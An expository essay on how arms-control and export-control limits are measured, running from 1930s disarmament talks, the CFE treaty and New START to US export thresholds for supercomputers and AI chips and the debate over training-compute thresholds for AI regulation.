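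In both cases, what a spending limit allows depends on prices. Suppose two countries may each spend 10 million a year on guns, and a gun costs 10,000 in the first and 20,000 in the second, which has to import them. The first can buy 1,000 guns and the second 500. If prices in the first country fall by a fifth, it can buy 1,250 under the same cap. Differences in pay distort comparisons of total spending even more, because a conscript costs far less than a volunteer, who must be paid enough to turn down other work.

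The Greek delegate raised the further problem of equipment a country already owned, which annual spending does not measure. If a country with full depots and a country with worn-out guns had the same cap, the first would stay ahead for as long as its weapons lasted. Delegates from Turkey and Romania wanted allowances for countries with little industry. Granting them all would have returned the conference to weighing national circumstances. The United States refused any budget limit for itself but offered to accept direct limits on its weapons if other countries could agree on a workable budget method.

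The commission passed the problem to experts, and a technical committee took it up again at the conference. Its seven members met several times a week for 17 months, according to TIME. Their report, the League of Nations' *National defence expenditure commission / Report of the Technical Committee* (1933), mainly addressed whether anyone could establish and control a country's total defence spending, and whether the spending on each force or on land and naval material could be separated.

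By then, governments had begun to drop the idea of limiting spending. Britain's plan of March 1933 had no spending limit, and Norway's delegate regretted the omission when the League of Nations debated the plan. A later Assembly recommended a convention under which states would publish their defence spending but not have to cap it. Publication avoids the hardest part of the problem, because an approximate figure can still be useful if no state has to stay under it.

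### The search for the offensive weapon

When the conference opened in 1932, several delegations hoped to ban the weapons an invader needs and allow the rest. The proposals the League of Nations compiled in March include one from Italy to start with materials "of a specifically aggressive character". If diplomats could identify such weapons by a physical property, they could ban every tank above a certain weight and every gun above a certain calibre, without needing budgets or a scale of national needs.

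In April the conference asked its land, naval and air commissions to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians. The land commission's June report is in the League of Nations conference papers. The commission's members agreed that guns above 320 mm could destroy the strongest forts and that guns of about 250 mm and above could destroy medium ones. They disagreed about the much smaller guns that most armies relied on. One group thought guns became threatening above about 100 mm, another above 155 mm and a third above 220 mm, while others considered the whole range up to 250 mm more necessary for defence than dangerous to it. Germany interpreted "about 100 mm" as 77 mm and over.

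The disagreement over tanks was wider. A large group wanted to include all of them. Another large group set the threshold at about 20 to 25 tons, because heavier tanks could crush obstacles and cross wider trenches. France set it at 70 tons, which it said was the lowest weight at which a tank could attack a modern fort.

The French argued that the heaviest tanks could be the most defensive. They moved slowly and needed prepared routes, so an army could use them as mobile fortresses behind its own lines, to close a gap the enemy had made. But light tanks of only 7 tons had reportedly broken through well-organised positions. If both claims were right, a tank's weight did not show whether it was suited to attack or defence.

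Whether a gun counted as offensive depended on the defences it faced. According to the experts, a 155 mm shell could go through 45 cm of concrete. It could do little to a fort with walls two metres thick, but a country that could afford only trenches had good reason to call the same gun offensive. Some delegations said that smaller calibres endangered weaker defenders. On that view, no single number could be right for both France and a small neighbour with no forts.

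The Dutch expert, General van Tuinen, made the best attempt to find a principle for limiting gun calibre. He argued that an invader cannot build concrete shelters on ground he has just taken, because concrete takes four or five weeks to harden. Only a defender on his own soil would have such shelters, so guns powerful enough to break them would mainly help the attacker. He concluded that 155 mm was enough for ordinary field works. His argument does not cover a defender who counter-attacks after a year of occupation, when the invader has had plenty of time to build concrete shelters.

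Some delegations also thought it pointless to ban light tanks when a factory could convert tractors into them. Poland wanted any ban to cover such conversions and the use of tractor factories to make tanks. The debate was supposed to be about weight, but these arguments brought war potential back into it.

The Soviet delegation, which wanted to cover all armoured vehicles and all guns above about 100 mm, complained that the commission had listed opinions instead of answering the question. It did not blame the experts, because it thought they were only expressing their governments' wishes. This view has some merit, but the question was also technically difficult. Even neutral experts would have found that attackers and defenders used the same guns.

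### The British figures of March 1933

Politicians then chose numbers without waiting for a principle. In June 1932 President Hoover proposed abolishing tanks, heavy guns and bombers (Davies, *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, 2004). Britain answered in July that it would abolish mobile guns above 155 mm and tanks above 20 tons (Hansard, 1932). In March 1933 Britain submitted a draft convention that filled in many of the blanks in the 1930 draft (League of Nations, *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation*, 1933).

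| | Views in June 1932 | Britain, July 1932 | British plan, March 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mobile gun | From about 100 mm to 250 mm | 155 mm | 105 mm for new guns, 155 mm for existing ones |
| Heaviest tank | From no tanks at all to 70 tons | 20 tons | 16 tons |

The troop limits in the draft's table are much more uneven than in Davies's summary of the plan, which allows 200,000 soldiers to every country except Russia. Germany, France, Italy and Poland could each keep 200,000 men at home, Czechoslovakia 100,000, the Soviet Union 500,000 and the smallest continental states 50,000. France could keep another 200,000 overseas. Six powers could have 500 military aeroplanes each. Countries not on the aircraft list, including Germany, had to stay at their level of 1 January 1933, and Germany could not lawfully have had any military aeroplanes on that date.

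The definitions grew longer once there were numerical limits to protect. Police counted as soldiers if they had machine guns, military training or enough transport and signalling equipment for tactical operations. Six hours of part-time training counted as one day of duty. A 4.5-inch gun (about 114 mm) counted as 105 mm in countries where it was the standard gun. This suited Britain, whose army used 4.5-inch howitzers. The drafters also dropped horsepower as a measure and limited each aeroplane to 3 tons, excluding crew, fuel and military equipment, but they allowed exceptions for troop-carriers and flying boats.

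The worst gap was in tanks. The plan limited their weight but left their number to further talks, so without a spending limit a country could have built as many 15-ton tanks as it could pay for. Limiting weight but not number had already produced the treaty cruisers of the 1920s.

The plan is a poor test of whether separate limits could have worked. Germany had won a promise of equal rights in December 1932. France then asked for a four-year trial of the inspection system, Britain agreed, and Germany left the conference in October 1933. The dispute was over supervision and the timing of German equality, not the 16-ton or 105 mm limits. Davies quotes Foreign Office officials who called the plan "simply a demonstration for internal consumption".

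### The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe

In November 1990 the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which put separate limits on five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance had a total limit for each kind, and no single country could hold more than about two-thirds to three-quarters of it.

| Category | Each alliance | Any one country |
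|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The negotiators of 1990 used the physical properties that the experts of 1932 had tried and failed to use, and chose similar values. A battle tank weighed at least 16.5 metric tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 mm, and artillery had a calibre of at least 100 mm. But these numbers now only decided which category a weapon belonged to, so nobody had to claim that a 17-tonne tank was aggressive and a 16-tonne one was not. A 16-tonne vehicle with the same gun counted as an armoured combat vehicle, so making a 17-tonne tank one tonne lighter moved it from one limit to another. Under the British plan of 1933, a 15-ton tank had not counted towards any limit.

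Within each category, the treaty counted every item equally. A new tank used up as much of the limit as a thirty-year-old one, so governments had a reason to scrap the old one first. The limits therefore reduced numbers more than they reduced fighting power. Still, by the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment, and inspectors from other countries had checked the work.

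Soviet officials looked for gaps in the treaty before it came into force. Before signing, they had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. Then they reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence and the naval infantry. The divisions' equipment stayed in the same region, but the officials argued that it no longer counted because the negotiators had left naval forces out. Other governments refused to ratify until Moscow gave way in 1991. Moscow could not have made this argument if the treaty had set a single total for all armed forces.

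The two alliance totals became outdated sooner than the five categories. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and some of its members later joined NATO. A revised treaty of 1999 would have replaced the alliance totals with national ones, but it never came into force. Russia stopped taking part in the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members that belonged to the treaty then suspended it. The treaty still exists legally for the remaining countries, but it no longer limits the forces it was written for.

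### New START and the bomber that counts as one

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had three limits for each side's long-range nuclear forces:

- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

The limits overlap on purpose. With only a warhead limit, a country could spread 1,550 warheads over 1,550 missiles that each had room for several more, and then add the extra warheads in a crisis. The limit on deployed missiles and bombers reduces that spare room, and the limit on launchers stops a country from keeping a large number of extra launchers in reserve.

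To check the second limit, each side had to know how many warheads were on a missile. Under the first START treaty, of 1991, officials assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of such missiles. New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried. This was more accurate, but inspectors had to visit bases and look at the front end of a missile after the host had opened it and covered it with a shroud. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year.

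That method fails for bombers because their weapons are normally in storage in peacetime, so a count of weapons on board would have been zero. The negotiators therefore counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Sixty such bombers counted as 60 warheads toward the limit of 1,550 but could carry 1,200. The 1991 treaty had counted most American bombers with long-range cruise missiles as ten warheads each.

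So a treaty with separate limits still kept a weight for bombers, which fell from ten to one between 1991 and 2010 while the aircraft stayed much the same. The usual defence of the low figure is that bombers take hours to arrive and a president can call them back, which makes them less useful than missiles for a surprise attack. The rule makes sense as a way to encourage bombers over missiles, but it gives a badly wrong count of weapons, and anyone who read 1,550 as the size of an arsenal was misled.

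New START also left out shorter-range nuclear weapons and warheads in storage. Russia has since developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that none of the three limits covered because it is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber. The treaty allowed either side to raise questions about a new kind of weapon in a joint commission, but it had no rule for how many warheads to count for each one.

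Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to stay within the numerical limits. Without inspections or data exchanges, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether Russia kept that promise. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

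## Export limits on computers and AI chips

Computers change faster than missiles, so their export thresholds need revising more often than a limit on warheads, which can stand for fifteen years. Between 1993 and 2002, American officials raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence almost a thousandfold, and they have since had to find new metrics as well. Exceeding the threshold triggers a requirement to apply for a licence, which the government can grant or refuse.

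### How officials rated a computer

From 1991 to 2006, export limits on computers used a metric called composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A 2001 edition of the *Commerce Control List*, part of the Export Administration Regulations, gives the calculation in three steps.

1. Find the speed of each "computing element", typically a unit that does arithmetic, from the time it takes to add or multiply. An element that needs 0.002 microseconds does 500 million operations a second.
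2. Multiply by a factor for the length of the numbers it handles, 1/3 + bits/96. The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers.
3. Add up the elements, counting the fastest in full and the others at a discount. Elements that share a memory count for 75% each. For the rest, the discount depends on how many there are and how fast their connections are.

Four 500-MTOPS elements that share a memory therefore score 500 + 3 × 0.75 × 500 = 1,625. Thirty-two 500-MTOPS elements with separate memories and fast connections score 12,125. But 32 separate 500-MTOPS machines joined by an ordinary office network are still rated at 500, because the regulations did not add together the ratings of machines on a local area network.

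### A thousandfold rise in ten years

Until 1994 the Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as a machine of 195 MTOPS or more, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). By March 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) was easing controls on single microprocessors of up to 12,000 MTOPS. The licence threshold for a group of countries that included China and Russia rose as follows:

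| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how officials chose these values. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials relied on a forecast that eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2001, and set the August 2000 threshold just above that level. In January 2002 they relied on a forecast that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when GAO asked the companies, only Unisys was making such a server. Defense Department officials told GAO that the choice of 190,000 MTOPS was based on the market and on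 what the administration thought it could control.

Whether this was a good metric with an outdated value depends on what the threshold was for. A nuclear weapons calculation that needs 10,000 MTOPS needs just as much after personal computers get faster. A 2001 study by the US nuclear weapons agency, which GAO cites, estimated that computers became significantly useful to Chinese weapons designers at about that level. The January 2002 threshold was 19 times as high. Officials had raised it because they concluded that they could no longer keep slower machines from anyone, not because they had found those machines harmless. The Register (2001) gives the same reason for the increases at the end of the Clinton administration.

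Federal law required the President to report on military uses as well as availability. GAO found that the President's August 2000 report discussed 22 of the 172 uses that an earlier government study had found running on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

### Ordinary machines joined together

In 2000 GAO reported that government and industry experts considered MTOPS "outdated and invalid". The rating depended mostly on clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory, so real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

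Clusters were a bigger problem because engineers could build them from ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence on its own. Some clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. Linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost. Experts at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, said people in China and India knew how to build such clusters.

Officials disagreed about how much clusters weakened the controls. The State Department thought clusters had made the controls unworkable, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. Some problems don't divide into parts that separate computers can work on at once, and the Los Alamos experts said a cluster was harder to run than to build. In 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because buyers could build clusters. In 2002 it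 objected to raising the limit because the change would give buyers machines they had struggled to build. The two positions are compatible if clusters could do some military work but not all of it, but then no single rating could show what a buyer was able to do.

GAO listed alternatives without endorsing any. Counting processors was simple, but engineers disagreed about what a processor was. A standard speed test would measure real performance, but the results varied with the operating system, and designers could design computers to score well on it. Some experts suggested controlling any computer fast enough to make the published list of the world's 500 most powerful. That threshold would have risen automatically, but it too would have followed the market rather than military uses. Most of the alternatives did not solve the cluster problem.

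### Adjusted peak performance

According to GAO, its criticism led to an expert panel. In April 2006 the United States replaced composite theoretical performance (CTP) with adjusted peak performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP overstated the scientific ability of cheap processors by up to a factor of two, because it gave credit for the short calculations they did in bulk for sound and video. CTP also undervalued vector supercomputers, expensive machines that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers.

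The new formula counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, measured in trillions of operations a second. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, because vector machines got closer to their theoretical speed on the programs that mattered. The result is in "weighted teraflops", and the licence threshold was 0.75. The formula is a small weighted index, and its designers admitted that 0.3 was a rough approximation. The 40 governments of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, still agreed to it without the kind of quarrels they had seen over the naval yardstick, because they were rating goods for sale to outsiders and the weights didn't make any member's own forces look weaker.

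*A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) gives a Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 ordinary AMD processors a score of 0.3 × 0.0052 × 1,024 = 1.6, more than twice the limit. If the same processors are put into 256 four-processor servers on a standard network, the whole cluster gets the score of one server, 0.006. The Cray's custom network made it better at some work, but not 256 times better. Officials knew that Chinese clusters were already among the world's fastest computers and took that into account when they set the threshold. The 2006 revision replaced a metric that ranked machines wrongly, but it also stopped counting the combined performance of clusters built from ordinary servers, which nobody could control.

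The new metric also gives a score of zero to any processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic, however fast it is. This mattered later because developers train AI models mostly with arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which officials had removed from the formula because it inflated the scores.

### The October 2022 test and the chips built to pass it

For AI chips the Commerce Department therefore wrote a new test, published in October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

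- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, was at least 4,800
- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting its own memory

The second condition reflected what officials had learned from clusters, where developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A chip with slow connections is less useful for this. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992 and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence.

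Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and its calculating speed unchanged. It later modified its next chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800. Nvidia could legally sell both without a licence because it had designed them to fit the limit, as navies did with the treaty cruisers of the 1920s.

The export rule covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so a designer could get under whichever was easier and leave the other alone. If exceeding either threshold had been enough, the designer would have had to stay under both. Slower connections between chips reduced performance somewhat, but programmers could work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which had these slower connections. Its software kept the chips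 calculating while data was in transit.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A year after the first test, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised it. The new rule dropped the connection speed and used two formulas:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

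performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The A100 does 156 trillion such steps a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its old score. Its area is 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04.

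A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, whatever its connections. This covered the A800 and the H800. A chip also needed a licence if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The density test was aimed at sellers who divide a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut an A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of only 2,496, but its area would also halve, so its density would still be 6.04. Chips in a band below these thresholds needed a licence or, in some cases, only advance notice to the government. This band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

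Nvidia designed to the new thresholds as well. Its H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2. This time getting under the line cost much more:

| Chip | TPP | Connections to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
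| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

The A800's connection speed was a third lower than the A100's. The H20's calculating speed was 85% lower than the H100's, so a customer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100. To pass the density test, the seller must also use a large, expensive piece of silicon for a slow chip. A rule can still be working when a product sits just below its threshold. If the metric tracks the danger well, the regulator wanted a weaker product, and the H20 was much weaker for training.

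Customers could still buy many slower chips and combine them into a cluster. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls rest on the assumption that governments can stop this, but provide no way to do so. A limit on performance density makes such a cluster more expensive but doesn't prevent buyers from building one.

### Memory bandwidth

TPP understated how well the H20 could run trained models. To produce each word or fragment of a word, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and for a single user this often takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, so the H20 could answer a single user up to a fifth faster. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because the chip then does far more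 arithmetic each time it reads the parameters.

TPP measures what matters most in training, so it was the wrong metric for controlling the use of trained models, which also worried officials by 2025. In 2000, a Defense Department official had described to GAO a possible control on memory bandwidth for a different kind of computer. The first AI rule to control memory bandwidth came in December 2024. It covered fast memory sold separately and set a threshold of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection bandwidth. In July, the government said it would grant licences.

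### The 2026 terms for China

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 also used TPP to set limits for whole countries. It would have limited most countries outside a group of close allies to a total of about 790 million TPP each through 2027, equivalent to some 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It objected mainly that the rule burdened business and offended the countries the rule ranked lower, so the repeal is not evidence for or against TPP as a metric. The regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still included application instructions for exports to countries with a TPP allocation.

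In January 2026 the US government loosened its licensing policy for AI chips exported to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, and equivalent or weaker chips. Sellers still need a licence, but officials now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

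A chip that exceeds either limit loses the easier review, so a designer can't qualify by slowing only the part that matters less, as Nvidia did with the A800. Both limits are close to the specifications of chips already on sale. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X has about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, so its TPP is less than 1% below the limit. Officials seem to have picked the chips first and then set the limits to fit them, as they did with the 26,000-MTOPS computers in 2000.

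Exports must meet other conditions besides the numerical thresholds. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists certification of sufficient supply in the United States, independent American testing, and checks on customers and on remote access to the chips. *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* (Loveless, 2026) reports that the government also takes a 25% share. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from other countries remain subject to a presumption of denial. In January, it was unclear how many chips China would accept. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that China was rejecting the H200.

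Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the rule by saying that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). That reason holds if the United States wants to stay a generation ahead, because the threshold should then rise as its own chips improve, and by 2026 Nvidia was selling chips with more than twice the H200's TPP. It does not hold if the aim is to deny China the ability to train a dangerous model, because an H200 is as useful for that as it was when officials presumed they would refuse its export. Officials cannot use the formulas to choose between these aims.

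### Why officials publish a number

Under all these rules, a seller can find out whether its product is over the limit without asking the government. The 2006 guide says that a rating for export control must be easy to complete, be independent of software, be open to government audit and give a single number. An exporter can usually calculate APP from the manufacturer's published specifications, and anyone with the A100's data sheet can likewise repeat the TPP calculation above.

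Rules that depend on judgment have been harder to follow. The 1996 policy set different limits for civilian and military buyers and left exporters to decide which kind of buyer they had. Another of GAO's *Export Controls* reports called this particularly troublesome in China, where the two were hard to tell apart. The government dropped the distinction in 2000 and went back to one number.

A formula keeps this advantage only while it stays simple. By the end of CTP's use, exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to calculate it, and according to the 2006 guide, even experts with those details had trouble agreeing on the answer. The 2023 rule also has a weakness, because some of its tests depend on whether the maker designed or marketed a chip for data centres.

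The main objection to thresholds that sellers can check is that designers can build chips to fall within them, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. The H20 complied with every published threshold, but the government controlled it by letter, and Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. Keeping this power lets officials stop chips that their formula missed, but it also means that companies designing chips for the Chinese market cannot rely on the formula.

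## The case for training compute and the objections to it

Nvidia got under the first export limits on AI chips by slowing the part of the chip that mattered less. A developer who wants to stay under a limit on training compute has a harder choice, because a model trained with fewer operations by the same methods is usually a worse model. This is one reason why two papers defend training compute as the metric for AI laws. One is by Heim and Koessler. The other, a law journal article called *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, is by Pistillo and colleagues. They make nearly the same argument:

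1. Training compute tracks what a model can do, and therefore how much harm it could cause.
2. A developer can calculate it cheaply.
3. The developer knows the figure before training ends, so precautions can start early.
4. Outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design or its training text.
5. High values single out a few rich developers, who can afford to comply.
6. No other metric does all of this, so regulators should use training compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

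Both papers defend the compute threshold only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler would let a developer drop any early precautions that later tests show to be unnecessary. They also think most AI rules should ignore compute, since a discriminatory hiring tool does the same harm however little compute went into it. Pistillo and colleagues call the threshold a trigger for further scrutiny and want lawmakers to provide a way to update it.

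A false alarm under such a trigger leads only to an unnecessary test, so the most important objections are about dangerous models below the threshold.

### Compute and capability

As developers add compute, parameters and training text, a model's loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Its abilities improve less smoothly. According to Pistillo and colleagues, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and the ability appeared only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

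Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for a near miss. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, and a larger model gets each digit right 90% of the time. The share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 59%, although accuracy on each digit has less than doubled. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or doesn't. On either view, a moderate increase in compute can give a model an ability that nobody has tested for, which is a reason to look at the largest models first.

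In the fullest criticism, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. She led the research lab of Cohere, which builds language models and therefore has a stake in how governments regulate them. Cohere turned her essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

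Much of her evidence is about small models that beat large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters.

These comparisons use parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in training compute. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion, so the usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for the small Llama. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute. The small Llama still performed better, which supports Hooker's argument, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

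She also points out that two models with the same training compute get the same rating even if only one has had safety training. This would be a serious fault if the rating were a final verdict, but it matters much less in a first filter, because later tests can distinguish the two models.

Hooker's objection to the specific numbers is harder to answer. Scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss, and researchers often base them on fewer than 100 models. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably with compute, while others have improved erratically. Nobody can therefore say how much compute it takes for a particular danger to appear, and Hooker finds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other value.

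Heim and Koessler's account partly confirms this. In mid-2024 the most advanced models had used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the European threshold covered the best existing models and the American one covered only models that did not exist yet. The two values reflect how much compute known models had used. A cautious official might well start looking there, but the values aren't estimates of how much compute makes a model dangerous.

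The two sides are close to agreement on specialised models. A 2023 American executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that one protein model had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. There is little research on how biological models scale, and biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many developers. Pistillo and colleagues add that MegaSyn, a small drug-design model, proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers set it to look for them.

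The defenders had a better reply for general-purpose language models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but points out that the best models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A filter for the most advanced models depends only on this second pattern, which stopped holding reliably in 2025.

### GPT-5 and reasoning training

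In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, then its best model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that the model probably took less training compute than its predecessor. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much compute as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to keep up that pace.

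Epoch AI attributes the drop to a change in how developers use compute. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and until recently it took about 100 times as much compute as post-training, which covers all the later stages and shapes how the model responds. Around September 2024, developers found a way to use much more compute in post-training through reasoning training. The model works through problems at length, and the training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

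Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train. OpenAI could have applied the new method to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training problems, and competition didn't leave it enough time.

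A joint post by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the rules, compares models' scores with and without reasoning training. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while a version of o1, which is probably GPT-4o with reasoning training, scored 77%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, though part of the gain comes from o1 spending longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reasoning training that took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

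A law that adds up every operation counts an operation in reasoning training the same as one in pre-training, much as the draft disarmament convention of 1930 counted a conscript's day of service the same as a veteran's. The total understates what a model with a lot of reasoning training can do.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because later stages usually added only about 1% more compute. That advice is less sound now because compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, it equals pre-training compute after eight months.

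The same arithmetic suggests that GPT-5 was an exception. Once reasoning training takes up half of the total compute, a developer can no longer expand it much without substantially raising the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Pre-training also still improved models, although for a while developers could improve them with less compute by expanding reasoning training. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the commentator tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicted from its pre-training compute.

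It is hard to check whether the old pattern has returned, because there are no reliable public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026 (those whose developers do not release the parameters). A regulator can demand the figures, but outside researchers testing the link between compute and capability must rely on open models and older estimates.

GPT-5 is stronger evidence against using compute to rank models by capability than against using it to select models for regulation. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much in pre-training, or 2 × 10^26. If GPT-5 took a tenth of GPT-4.5's total, a figure chosen only for illustration, it used 2 × 10^25. A ranking by compute would then place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is the better model. The European threshold of 10^25 would still cover both models, but a threshold of 10^26 would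 miss GPT-5.

### Capable models below the threshold

Some capable models are below even the European threshold. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding a fifth for reasoning training would bring the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under half the threshold. Kimi K2, another Chinese model from 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train.

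Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a personal computer trail the frontier by a year or less. It concludes that any ability that appears at the frontier will likely be widely available, without restrictions, within about a year.

Whether these models count as misses depends on what a full examination would find, since being good at mathematics doesn't make a model dangerous. But the lag is a problem for the defenders, because if this year's largest model turns out to be dangerous, next year's small ones may be too, and a compute threshold of 10^25 won't flag them.

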